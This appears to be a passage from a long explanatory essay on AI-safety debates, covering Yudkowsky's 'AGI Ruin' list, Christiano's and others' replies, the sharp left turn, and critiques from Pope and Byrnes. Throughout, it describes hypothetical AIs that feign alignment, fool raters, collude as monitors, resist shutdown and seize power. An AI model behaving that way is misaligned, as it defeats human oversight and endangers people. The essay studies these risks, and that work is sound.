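Some forecasters have kept Cotra's method and dropped the biology. Daniel Kokotajlo commented on her 2020 post that everyone's forecasts should be variations on her model, which he compared to the models climate scientists use. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose model also tracks computation adjusted for better algorithms. It uses METR's estimates of how long a task AIs can complete in place of the brain, and it predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The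 group still has to guess how long a task AIs must be able to complete before that happens. It guessed that AIs could seriously speed up their own improvement once they could complete tasks of somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. In August 2026 it said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. METR's measurements can't settle these guesses in advance, just as Moravec couldn't learn from the retina how much computing power strong AI would need.

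## How did moderates answer the 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), Yudkowsky collected his reasons for expecting that people won't survive transformative AI. He had tried several times to organise the argument well but gave up, because readers have different grounds for hope and want their own answered first. He instead published 43 numbered points, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted a large part of the list but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident about the rest.

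Yudkowsky would have counted an AGI as a success if it carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but claimed that they were not on course to solve it in time and that the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

### What the list claims

Points 1 to 9 concern the size of the task and the deadline. Yudkowsky saw no reason for AI to stop at human ability, and cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, which passed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing itself. He argued that a much smarter AI with an internet connection could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, pay somebody to mix the proteins, and obtain molecular machines that kill everyone at once. If the leading groups agreed not to build AGI,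 they would only gain time, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so he still thought an early group had to carry out a pivotal act.

Points 10 to 24 contain the technical argument. Yudkowsky thought developers couldn't reliably give an AI a chosen aim by rewarding good behaviour. People generate the reward, so an AI can also get it by deceiving or replacing them. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns the mistakes too. Developers could try to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, but he thought this much too complicated for a first attempt. They could instead build one that lets people correct it, but accepting correction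 conflicts with the reasoning that makes an AI effective. He compared building such an AI to teaching a system arithmetic and then getting it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

In points 25 to 36, Yudkowsky argued that inspecting AIs was unlikely to prevent disaster. He said nobody knows what the numbers inside a large network mean, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. He also thought that AIs set to watch each other would strike deals. In his example, one AI designs nanomachines and secretly wants staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer offers the checker half the universe to let a design through.

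The last seven points are about the research field. Yudkowsky wrote that most people in AI safety choose problems they can appear to succeed at, and that nobody has a plan. He took it as a bad sign that, after twenty-one years, he was still the one writing the list.

### The first critical try

According to Yudkowsky, practically all of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI able to kill everyone. An AI could reach that point without permission to do anything dangerous. It would be enough for it to be able to get online secretly and hire someone to assemble nanomachines, or to hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. His argument runs as follows:

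1. People need an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, and any AI that powerful could also kill them.
2. Developers can't train such an AI by letting it act, seeing whether it kills its operators and then correcting it. They have to train it while it is still too weak for a failure to be fatal.
3. The alignment they produce must therefore hold in a situation the AI has never been in, where it really could defeat its makers.
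4. An AI's abilities carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment does, a claim that Soares developed that summer into the sharp left turn.

Yudkowsky also thought that many problems would not show up early enough to study. One of them is an AI that acts more aligned than it is to fool its developers. Lacking better information, he guessed that about half of the problems would appear only after this deception began. Researchers could try to produce those problems early in a laboratory, but they would first have to predict them.

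Christiano replied that the order of the problems makes little difference to the odds. He argued that if people fail to solve deception, they die regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can then study the rest. He also thought researchers could study deception itself in advance. His reasoning about the order is sound, but it assumes that a solution to deception found in weak AIs will still work in strong ones, which is the third step of Yudkowsky's argument.

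### What Christiano accepted

Christiano listed 19 agreements before his 27 disagreements, and the agreements would alarm most people outside the field. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AIs would deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI first having a large impact on it, and possibly within months. He thought there would probably be no consensus about the danger until AI already posed an appreciable risk of catastrophe each year. In 2019 he had thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to such a challenge, and COVID had made him less confident.

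He also accepted several of the technical points. He doubted that developers could design a reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximize. He agreed that rewarding an AI doesn't by itself make it want reward, and that a capable AI with almost any aim would behave well in training to preserve its influence. He thought AIs would learn how the world works more reliably than they would learn to be kind, and that an AI trained to imitate someone trying to be nice would eventually model whatever process produced the examples, without learning to be nice in general.

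Christiano thought ordinary commercial pressure wouldn't solve alignment. People usually solve technical problems by fixing what breaks, but he thought companies would probably be able to sell useful AI with alignment unsolved. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, disagreed with both Christiano and Yudkowsky about this. He thought many commercial uses might depend on solving alignment problems. For example, nobody could deploy an automated power grid that kept doing unsafe things. Marks had privately written his own objections to Yudkowsky's list, and about ten of them matched Christiano's.

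### Learning from smaller failures

Christiano's disagreements explain how he could accept so much of the list and still, a year later, put the chance of AI takeover at 22%. He agreed that people will have only one critical try at alignment, but accused Yudkowsky of often sliding from there to the claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, theoretical questions to answer, and standards they couldn't yet meet for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI. They could make progress on all of these by ordinary trial and error, but nothing would force developers to do the work before they built AGI. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions to solve, without adding nearly as much to the scientific difficulty.

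He also argued that alignment doesn't have to survive a sudden leap in intelligence, because developers train their systems continuously and can keep correcting an AI as it improves. A commenter replied with the good point that the important change is from an AI that can't defeat its makers to one that can. An AI that intended to betray them would wait until it was confident of winning, so developers would have no examples of betrayal to train on, however gradually its intelligence grew.

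Christiano thought that AIs couldn't hide their abilities while lying in wait. He argued that training rewards impressive results, so it weeds out AIs that hold back, and that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have done things almost as impressive. Another commenter considered training too imperfect to guarantee this, and doubted that the last harmless AI would look obviously more alarming than any other advance. Christiano's argument is stronger against hidden abilities than hidden intentions, because by his own account a capable AI with a bad aim would still do well on its tasks to keep its influence.

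### Pivotal acts and AI's help with research

Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period without one decisive action, by speeding up alignment research, showing people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also argued that governments would see a laboratory strong enough to shut down everyone else's computers as a threat to their existence, because it could also dictate a new world order. He admitted that it would be historically unusual for governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means, but he gave this much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival.

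One commenter listed opportunities that an aligned AI would leave unused because people wouldn't let it run their nuclear weapons systems, improve itself without limit, or release defensive nanomachines that spread across borders and harm wildlife. A hostile AI wouldn't ask for permission, and it could choose whichever attack is hardest to defend against, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. This weakens Christiano's point about free energy but not his other two proposals.

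The more important proposal was for AIs to help with alignment research. Christiano expected AIs to start contributing in small ways, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He agreed with Yudkowsky that this doesn't make the problem go away, but he thought it defeated the argument that self-improving AI would quickly outpace safety work.

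Using AIs to speed up alignment research may not give people enough time if AIs speed up other AI research equally. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twenty years away. If AIs double the speed of both, the figures become five and ten, and dangerous AI still arrives first. People gain only if AIs help alignment more than they help other AI research, or if companies move people and computers to alignment as the danger grows. A commenter called this second condition one of the proposal's hidden cruxes.

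Christiano withdrew part of his 22nd disagreement in the comments. He had written that AIs would transform the world and make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in the post thought this was a very high bar. Christiano replied that his claim was incorrect and crossed out the words about human contributions, though he still thought AIs might contribute a lot compared with people. The crossed-out words had implied that AIs could take over all alignment work while still weaker than people in many ways.

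The amount of time left affects most of these arguments. Christiano told commenters that he gave about a 15% chance of a singularity, meaning runaway change driven by AI, by 2030 and 40% by 2040. One commenter replied that anyone who put the chance at 50% by 2030 should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress in interpretability and fewer useful warnings. The commenter thought Christiano's median future, in which people are still in control in 2035 after thirteen more years of alignment research, had a better than even chance of turning out all right.

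### Hard problems and impossible ones

Christiano thought Yudkowsky treated evidence that a problem is hard as evidence that nobody will solve it. For example, the list cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people shut it down. Christiano replied that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He thought "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

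Christiano added that critics of a line of research have to consider every version that future researchers might try. For instance, Yudkowsky's objection to training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts doesn't apply to researchers who use the detector only to look for such thoughts. Yudkowsky had already argued in the list that if researchers find out that a moderately capable AI is planning to kill everyone, they still don't know how to build a stronger one that isn't, and a less careful company may go ahead anyway. Christiano thought he was too pessimistic about how much interpretability could achieve, and said that he knew little about the current state of the field.

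Yudkowsky also wrote that worlds that survive have a written plan decades in advance. Christiano doubted that most surviving worlds would have one, and Ngo remarked that the Wright brothers' plan for flying wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard. When a commenter pressed him, Christiano conceded that nobody had a plan with an acceptably high chance of working under even mildly pessimistic assumptions. Many people hoped to delay AGI by six months to two years if things looked risky, but he wouldn't call that a plan.

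Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's authority on how research works. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Spending on AI since 2022 has so far supported Christiano on the second point. Christiano also rejected the claim that nobody else could have written the list. The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, describes at least ten difficulties that he considered as serious as the list's technical ones, and about half of them are also on the list. One that is not on the list is that an AI that understands people, even if its training data contains no human errors, may learn to predict what a person would say, and will then repeat human errors on questions that people get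 wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy, who mostly sympathises with Yudkowsky's side, reviewed the exchange in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023). She traced their disagreement to different views on takeoff speed, on whether researchers can align AIs built with ordinary machine learning, and on how to argue about such questions. She also found Christiano hard to follow in places because he answered Yudkowsky's claims without first restating them.

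### Evolution and reward

In the list, Yudkowsky relied heavily on the argument he had used with Ngo, that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness without making them pursue it and that AI training will fail in the same way. He expected readers to object that AI training differs from natural selection, and warned them that evolution was the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence.

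Alex Turner answered in the comments that the case doesn't show what Yudkowsky took it to show. Turner argued that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, as Ngo had pointed out in 2021, so no reward could strengthen a desire for it. They did think about people and tasty food, and humans reliably come to care about both.

Turner made a similar objection to point 19, which says that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about particular things in the world rather than about its reward or the data from its sensors. He replied that human genes constantly produce people who care about such things, probably using fairly crude rewards, and that children remain excited about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. He said the list had made him think alignment was easier, because he had expected Yudkowsky to reveal worse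 obstacles.

Another commenter thought Turner went too far in calling the problem solved. Humans predictably grow up to care about certain things, but nobody chose those things in advance and then instilled them, as an AI developer has to. Turner was unsure how much this mattered, and guessed that developers would need a method flexible enough to make an AI care about whatever they chose, whether dogs, cheese wheels or cooperating with humans. His examples show that a learning process can produce minds that care about the outside world, but not that developers can choose what those minds care about.

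Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers shape AI deliberately. He thought that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of present humans. That would be reassuring about AIs somewhat more capable than people, but less so about a superintelligence.

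### A survey at DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the list's arguments one by one and published the results, without names, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed most with claims about the danger itself, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that an AI may not adopt the goal its developers train it on, and that corrigibility goes against an AI's other reasoning.

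The team disagreed most with the claim that the world needs a pivotal act. They accepted that the period of danger has to end, but not that a few people must end it with one sudden action. Most also rejected the claims that researchers must be able to discover the difficulties unaided and that survival requires the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted. They were divided on whether countries and companies could cooperate to hold back AGI, and on whether abilities generalise further than alignment. Members often agreed with a statement but not with how much Yudkowsky thought it raised the risk. They gave each point only one rating, which couldn't record both opinions, so a high rating for one of his premises doesn't mean the team shared his conclusion.

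### The 2026 restatement

Yudkowsky returned to the first critical try in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His point was that people can learn a great deal from tests on weaker AIs and still get only one attempt at the real thing. He complained that people in AI safety kept mistaking this for the claim that such tests teach nothing, or that researchers must work everything out from pure theory.

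Most of his examples come from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could repair its software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe after eleven months in flight, probably because leaked fuel vapour had built up in zero gravity in a way that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. France designed the Maginot Line around the lessons of the First World War, and Germany invaded through the Ardennes forest instead.

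Yudkowsky thinks the difference between testing and use is much greater for superintelligence. An AI too weak to defeat people can work that out, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it is stronger. He compared this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He also argued that good engineers succeed with one attempt mainly because they refuse projects they don't understand. An aerospace engineer would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, and scientists understand ageing far better than they understand the inner workings of a language model.

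In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research as having said the sort of thing Yudkowsky was complaining about. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's complaint with an analogy in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob misses the point by telling her that selling paintings brings in money. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people will learn enough, and that Christiano had made it sound as though Yudkowsky thought they would learn nothing.

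Another commenter checked Christiano's and Marks's descriptions against the 2022 list. According to the list, people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker AIs, but it is so negative about the value of that information that the commenter called Christiano's wording only a mild exaggeration. The commenter also thought Marks had summarized the list accurately in writing that the phrase "first critical try" downplays trial and error.

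A third commenter pointed out that a one-shot project isn't necessarily likely to fail. Germany had only one attempt at its 1940 invasion, and it worked. Another participant suggested asking separately how likely an attempt is to kill everyone and how much it differs from all previous attempts together. Yudkowsky's argument works only if both are high. His examples show that a modest difference can ruin a well-understood project, but they can't show how different a superintelligence will be from the AIs that developers test beforehand.

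Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's, therefore thought the dispute was about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will still apply to dangerous ones. He found the "first critical try" hard to define. It could mean the moment when AIs could first take over if they all conspired, the whole process of handing safety research over to AIs, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

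Marks restated his view as a series of critical tries. Each new level of ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, until people can hand over to AIs that will manage the danger from then on. Work done with weaker AIs at each level can lower the risk at the next. For example, if there are five levels with a 20% risk each, the chance of surviving all of them is about 33%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, that chance rises to about 59%. Yudkowsky expects preparation to help far less, because one dangerous problem that never appeared in the weaker AIs would be enough to kill everyone. Marks thought Yudkowsky had never dealt with the best reasons for expecting it to help more, and said the new post had not changed his estimate.

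## Will alignment fail when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise?

Yudkowsky claims in his list that an AI's abilities generalise more readily than its alignment does. If this were true, work on weaker AIs would be much less useful. Shah and Yudkowsky had argued about the claim over three sessions in November 2021, before Soares developed it into the "sharp left turn".

### From safe training to dangerous abilities

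Shah complained that stories about AI disaster described concretely how an AI might kill everyone but were vague about how it came to want that. Yudkowsky offered a story about a scaled-up relative of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its developers train it on every video game, text, images, computer puzzles and simple tasks for robots. While they are debating whether to let it trade stocks, it starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them.

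Shah asked what caused that. Yudkowsky answered that the system had become better at planning and had absorbed enough text to understand the humans who write it. It then planned around people as it had once planned around Goombas, the small enemies players stamp on in Super Mario Bros. He expected the developers to recognise the warning sign, but thought they could only make the symptom disappear while AGI became easier for others to build. Shah doubted this would happen so quickly but agreed it would happen eventually.

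They differed more over a remedy. Shah imagined developers training the system to reply to tweets and emails while users rated its answers. The system would be too weak at that stage to manipulate the raters, and nobody would train it on anything like designing nanomachines. Yudkowsky objected that any task big enough to save the world would be extremely far outside those examples. Shah saw no particular reason to expect the training to carry over safely, but no strong reason to expect it to fail. He used Yudkowsky's own argument about cars against him, saying that if a system trained only on blue cars can drive red ones, good behaviour might carry over too.

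Yudkowsky agreed that some things carry over, since humans went from the savannah to outer space. He wrote, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah said he didn't see why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly.

Soares gave the clearest reason to expect failure. He argued that ways of thinking that help with many kinds of problem are implicit in the problems themselves and have a simple mathematical structure, so training constantly teaches them. The particular values that developers want aren't implicit in the problems and have no simple boundary, and training teaches them much less directly. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in internet text, which an AI learns to predict, and that training on human ratings is not very far removed from values. This answers part of Soares's argument by identifying where an AI could learn the right concepts,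 but it doesn't show that the AI will adopt them as its own aims.

### What accepting correction proves

Shah also brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Such an AI asks useful questions and is careful about irreversible actions while it is unsure. Shah thought this showed that a very effective planner could still try to help people.

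Yudkowsky agreed that an AI can consistently learn its goal from evidence, and said he had written the idea down himself in 2001. But he argued that its designers must tell it how human behaviour relates to human wishes, which nobody knows how to do accurately. If they get this slightly wrong, the AI will still pull someone back from a cliff edge while it is weak, but as it learns more it will become confident in a goal that people wouldn't share and stop listening to them.

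Soares said that the point of corrigibility is to let people survive getting their first attempt wrong. He said a weak AI might accept correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good and finds the correction useful, or because it has some other goal and calculates that accepting is safer than risking a shutdown. All three kinds of AI behave alike until they are strong enough to refuse.

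Shah then asked whether a highly intelligent person could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares answered that he would be capable of it but not motivated to do it. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares did not dispute that, but said that anyone who has a powerful AI that only makes plans to reach a given goal corrigibly has solved most of the problem, and that aiming the AI is the hard part.

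### Why the wrong aim?

By the last session, Shah thought the argument was circular. Whenever he asked why the AI would have a misaligned goal, he got an answer about what a capable AI with a misaligned goal would do. He listed four reasons himself, including that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good and that human feedback contains errors, but he didn't think they made disaster nearly certain.

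Yudkowsky had sketched one mechanism during that session. An AI that predicts text about science must do the science internally. Training might produce 66 separate drives, each of which helps with some kind of prediction. As the AI became more capable, the drives might combine into a single goal other than accurate prediction, and the AI would keep predicting well only while it expected people to check.

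He ran out of energy before answering Shah fully, but added a reply later because he disliked ending the series on a major open question. The reply gave two kinds of reason to expect alignment to fail as abilities generalise. The first is that training on a precise objective produces an AI whose aims only happen to match that objective in training, and the AI keeps pursuing those aims in new situations where they no longer match. The second, which he later put on his list, is that an AI that learns human ratings perfectly also learns the raters' mistakes. If it tries fooling the raters and gets a high score, it correctly concludes that fooling them is part of what it is supposed to maximise.

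The second problem can arise without a sudden jump in ability or a failure to generalise, so evidence against the sharp left turn is not evidence against it. Better learning of the ratings reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Shah had already said that the AI might learn quite accurately what produces the ratings, since it would know the relevant human concepts from its earlier training.

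Shah's remaining objection was to Yudkowsky's confidence. He usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that people would almost certainly die if it went unsolved. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets. The strains on a rocket are large relative to the strength of its materials, so when engineers misunderstand one, it rarely flies better than they expected. The comparison holds only if alignment is a similarly narrow target, which Shah doubted. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but withdrew the offer when he realised that Yudkowsky meant the failure that would kill everybody.

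In a closing note to the series, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly through the arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He suggested that others stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview and try to inhabit it well enough to work out Yudkowsky's conclusions themselves.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares set out the claim at length. He thought alignment looked like an ordinary problem of mastering a scientific field, not an extraordinarily difficult one. He was pessimistic because he saw almost nobody working on what he considered the central difficulty.

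His argument begins with a team whose AI starts to do well far outside its training. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to more or less threaten the world by itself. It may not need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Soares expected this because he thought many different kinds of training push a mind toward the same good reasoning. Training on video games and training on chemistry both reward accurate beliefs and efficient plans. One simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every particular sum. An AI that has partly learned this reasoning can apply it to problems it has never seen.

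The valley doesn't determine what the AI uses its reasoning for, and Soares knew of no comparable valley that pulls its goals towards human ones. He also thought that sliding into the first valley would break any alignment the developers had achieved. If an AI has merely learned the habit of letting operators switch it off, then once it reasons well it will notice that staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, and the habit will have to withstand that reasoning.

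He illustrated this with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from games, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. They conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly generalise. The AI was also trained not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works because accurate beliefs help with everything. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive the staff when that is useful.

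The analogy with evolution supports the whole sequence. Natural selection favoured apes that reproduced, but those apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, yet they didn't start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but they don't ask to have their love of good food replaced by a desire to maximise their offspring.

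Soares said that the turn doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He acknowledged that many people expected weaker AIs to transform the world first, which would leave no single system so far ahead. He replied only that humans had broken sharply with earlier trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

### The claims taken apart

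Later in 2022 the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues split the scenario into separate claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*:

| Claim | What it says |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An AI's abilities will generalise far, to many fields. |
| 1a (optional) | Abilities in different fields will generalise at the same time. |
| 1b (optional) | They will do so in a sudden transition and not continuously. |
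| 2 | Alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition. |
| 3 | People will be unable to intervene, because they don't notice in time or can't fix the problem in time. |

The split lets a critic reject one claim and keep the rest. For example, someone who thinks AI progress is gradual denies claim 1b but may still accept that abilities will eventually reach very far.

In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed the breakdown, but compared it with a broader account of AI catastrophe on which her team had reached a consensus. That account needs claims 1 and 3, but it doesn't need abilities to generalise simultaneously or abruptly, or claim 2 in its strong form. It probably needs a weaker version of claim 2, since an AI can deceive its developers only if their tools miss the deception. She expected most such failures to happen for reasons other than the methods being fundamentally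 unsuited to more powerful systems.

This removes most of what is distinctive about Soares's scenario but leaves the danger in place. It also changes what researchers should do, because today's methods are nearly useless for the AIs that matter if claim 2 holds in its strong form, but improving tools for catching deception is the right work if only the weaker form holds.

### Each side finds the other vague

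Soares then reviewed several research programmes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and argued that nearly all of them neglected the sharp left turn. One was the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its researchers want to train a "reporter", an added part of an AI that truthfully reveals what the AI knows.

Soares raised two objections. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from the training process that developers can monitor, just as most human technology accumulated in culture and not in genes. Second, the AI's concepts might quickly become unreadable. To illustrate the second, he imagined someone who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode their vision very well. This person plans to correct the animals' hunger instinct once they are clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but the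 scanning stops working just as they reach that point.

Christiano, who led the centre, answered in the comments. His team writes down specific ways an AI might succeed far outside its training. It might have learned a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, reason from true premises through longer chains of logic, or go on learning by trial and error after release. For each, the team asks whether the reporter would generalise as far, and adds any gap it finds to a list of problems. None of the cases he had considered looked fatal. He thought talk of a "capabilities well" wouldn't help until Soares explained what the well looks like inside an AI and why a particular method fails there. He allowed that his own hopes for ELK were also too vague to engage with, and that Soares could fairly say so.

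John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, sided with Soares. He thought Christiano was assuming that stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. He argued that when many strategies seem to run into similar obstacles, researchers should try to work out what the obstacles have in common, even before they can define it. He compared ignoring such evidence until someone can formalise it to claiming to have no idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until the final trial reports its results.

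Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant having examples, not being "formal", and he thought the sharp left turn had none. In his view, existing proposals all fail for simpler reasons that researchers can describe, such as an AI deceiving its trainers or exploiting human mistakes. Nobody had a proposal that survived all of those and then failed because of the turn. He would have been more persuaded if Soares had collected many failures and named what they shared.

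His argument is stronger on evidence, because identifying a pattern requires cases. But Wentworth's worry remains. If the most dangerous failure appears only in AIs that nobody has built, researchers who work from failures they can describe will leave it until last or miss it.

One commenter suggested that the disagreement was symmetrical, with Christiano asking for concrete problems and Soares for concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He found Soares and Yudkowsky vague about everything, and guessed that they thought he was concrete only about the parts that didn't matter.

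Shah agreed that his preferred approaches mostly wouldn't help if the sharp left turn happened as Soares described, but he thought it unlikely and worked on the situations he did expect. He suspected that he and Soares differed most plainly over whether abilities have one natural structure. If stronger supervision can change that structure, AIs may not all converge on the same one. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, and doubted that anyone knew how far past human level the turn would come.

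### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope disputed the analogy itself in April 2023, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He agreed that human abilities had rapidly surpassed anything natural selection had directly built, but he thought this had happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

An animal's brain learns throughout its life, while its species' genes change once a generation. If a brain adjusts itself once a second, it makes almost 800 million adjustments in 25 years, about the time evolution takes to make one. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Once humans could reliably pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated and progress no longer depended on slow genetic change. Pope sees this as a one-time gain from no longer losing so much learning.

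AI training has no such waste to end, because developers adjust the network directly, as learning adjusts a brain, and keep the results. Training data also already contains much of what human culture has preserved. To repeat evolution's experience, Pope argued, developers would have to build a learner inside their AI with aims unrelated to their own, give it billions of times more learning than their own training provides, and leave it unsupervised. He accepted that AI might improve very quickly by other routes, such as doing AI research or choosing its own training data, but did not think evolution was evidence about those.

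The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in October 2023 that the claim of "no evidence" went much too far. He argued that even if culture explains the human jump, the example shows that a mind can cross a threshold and then gain abilities through a channel outside the control of the process that built it. AIs might find a different channel, and the routes to rapid improvement that Pope had listed looked to him like candidates. Pope answered that he had not meant evolution was irrelevant in principle, only that it adds nothing once people take account of the direct evidence they now have about how machine learning works.

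In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, objected to the biology that both men relied on. Other animals also pass on what they learn, and neighbouring groups of chimpanzees have different traditions of tool use, so passing on knowledge can't by itself explain why only humans made such a jump in ability. Genes and culture also changed each other over a very long time. Without a settled explanation, nobody can be confident that the jump was a single gain that can't recur, or that it reveals a general law about minds.

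Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's positive story more than his criticism of Soares. Pope's comparison of how often genes and brains change doesn't depend on exactly how culture began, and it is enough to show that evolution is a poor model of a developer who adjusts a network millions of times and watches the results. But the comparison leaves out that a language model can figure things out during a long task that its developers never store in the network. The model loses these discoveries when the task ends, much as an animal loses what it has learned when it dies. If developers found a good way for AIs to keep and share them, that would show that some of the waste Pope thought was gone had remained.

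Soares's valley argument doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. Without it, he could still argue that training rewards sound reasoning in every task and human values in only a few, but he would lose his one real example of a general intelligence that did not keep the goal it was optimised for.

### The version that survives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might resemble the human brain, reviewed the dispute in January 2025 in *Sharp Left Turn discourse: an opinionated review*. He had never liked the evolution analogy, and in a comment on Soares's 2022 post about research plans he had proposed comparing AI training code with learning over one human lifetime instead. In the evolution analogy, a trained AI thinks and learns for the equivalent of billions of seconds between adjustments by its developers, and a sharp left turn could occur in that time. In Byrnes's analogy, there would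 be millions of small turns, as the AI learned that objects persist when out of sight, or that it was a program running on a computer. Each discovery would almost certainly improve its abilities and might upset its alignment.

In the review, Byrnes tied the dispute to autonomous learning, in which a learner works things out without being given the answers. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with no outside teacher, because people can notice when an idea doesn't hold together and can test it against the world. An AI that learned this way could keep extending its abilities on its own, but its values would have no such check, because an AI can't discover by experiment that it has the wrong aims.

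The opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, has some force for language models, which have learned mostly from human writing. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that it is probably true, since judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. A model trained on a wide range of text may understand what people value even in situations where it doesn't know how to act. But a model can understand values without caring about them, a point that had already come up in the exchange between Shah and Soares.

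Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2021. He doubted that a network trained only on text would learn to engineer new things before the world ended, and expected the danger to come from a system he called Living Zero, which would keep learning from its own activity. So the claim is most defensible without the analogy with evolution or the single dramatic moment. In that form, the claim is that alignment achieved by training on human examples and ratings may fail as AIs come to learn mainly from their own trials, because those trials correct mistakes about the world but not mistaken aims. Developers now do some training of this kind in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. How far it will spread to fields without quick checks is still uncertain.

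Soares said in advance that a language model answering moral questions well wouldn't reassure him, because he expected it to answer them as well as it answers other questions. He noted that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, yet nobody expects an enhanced chimpanzee to be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. He admitted that his view had the "inconvenient property" that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late.

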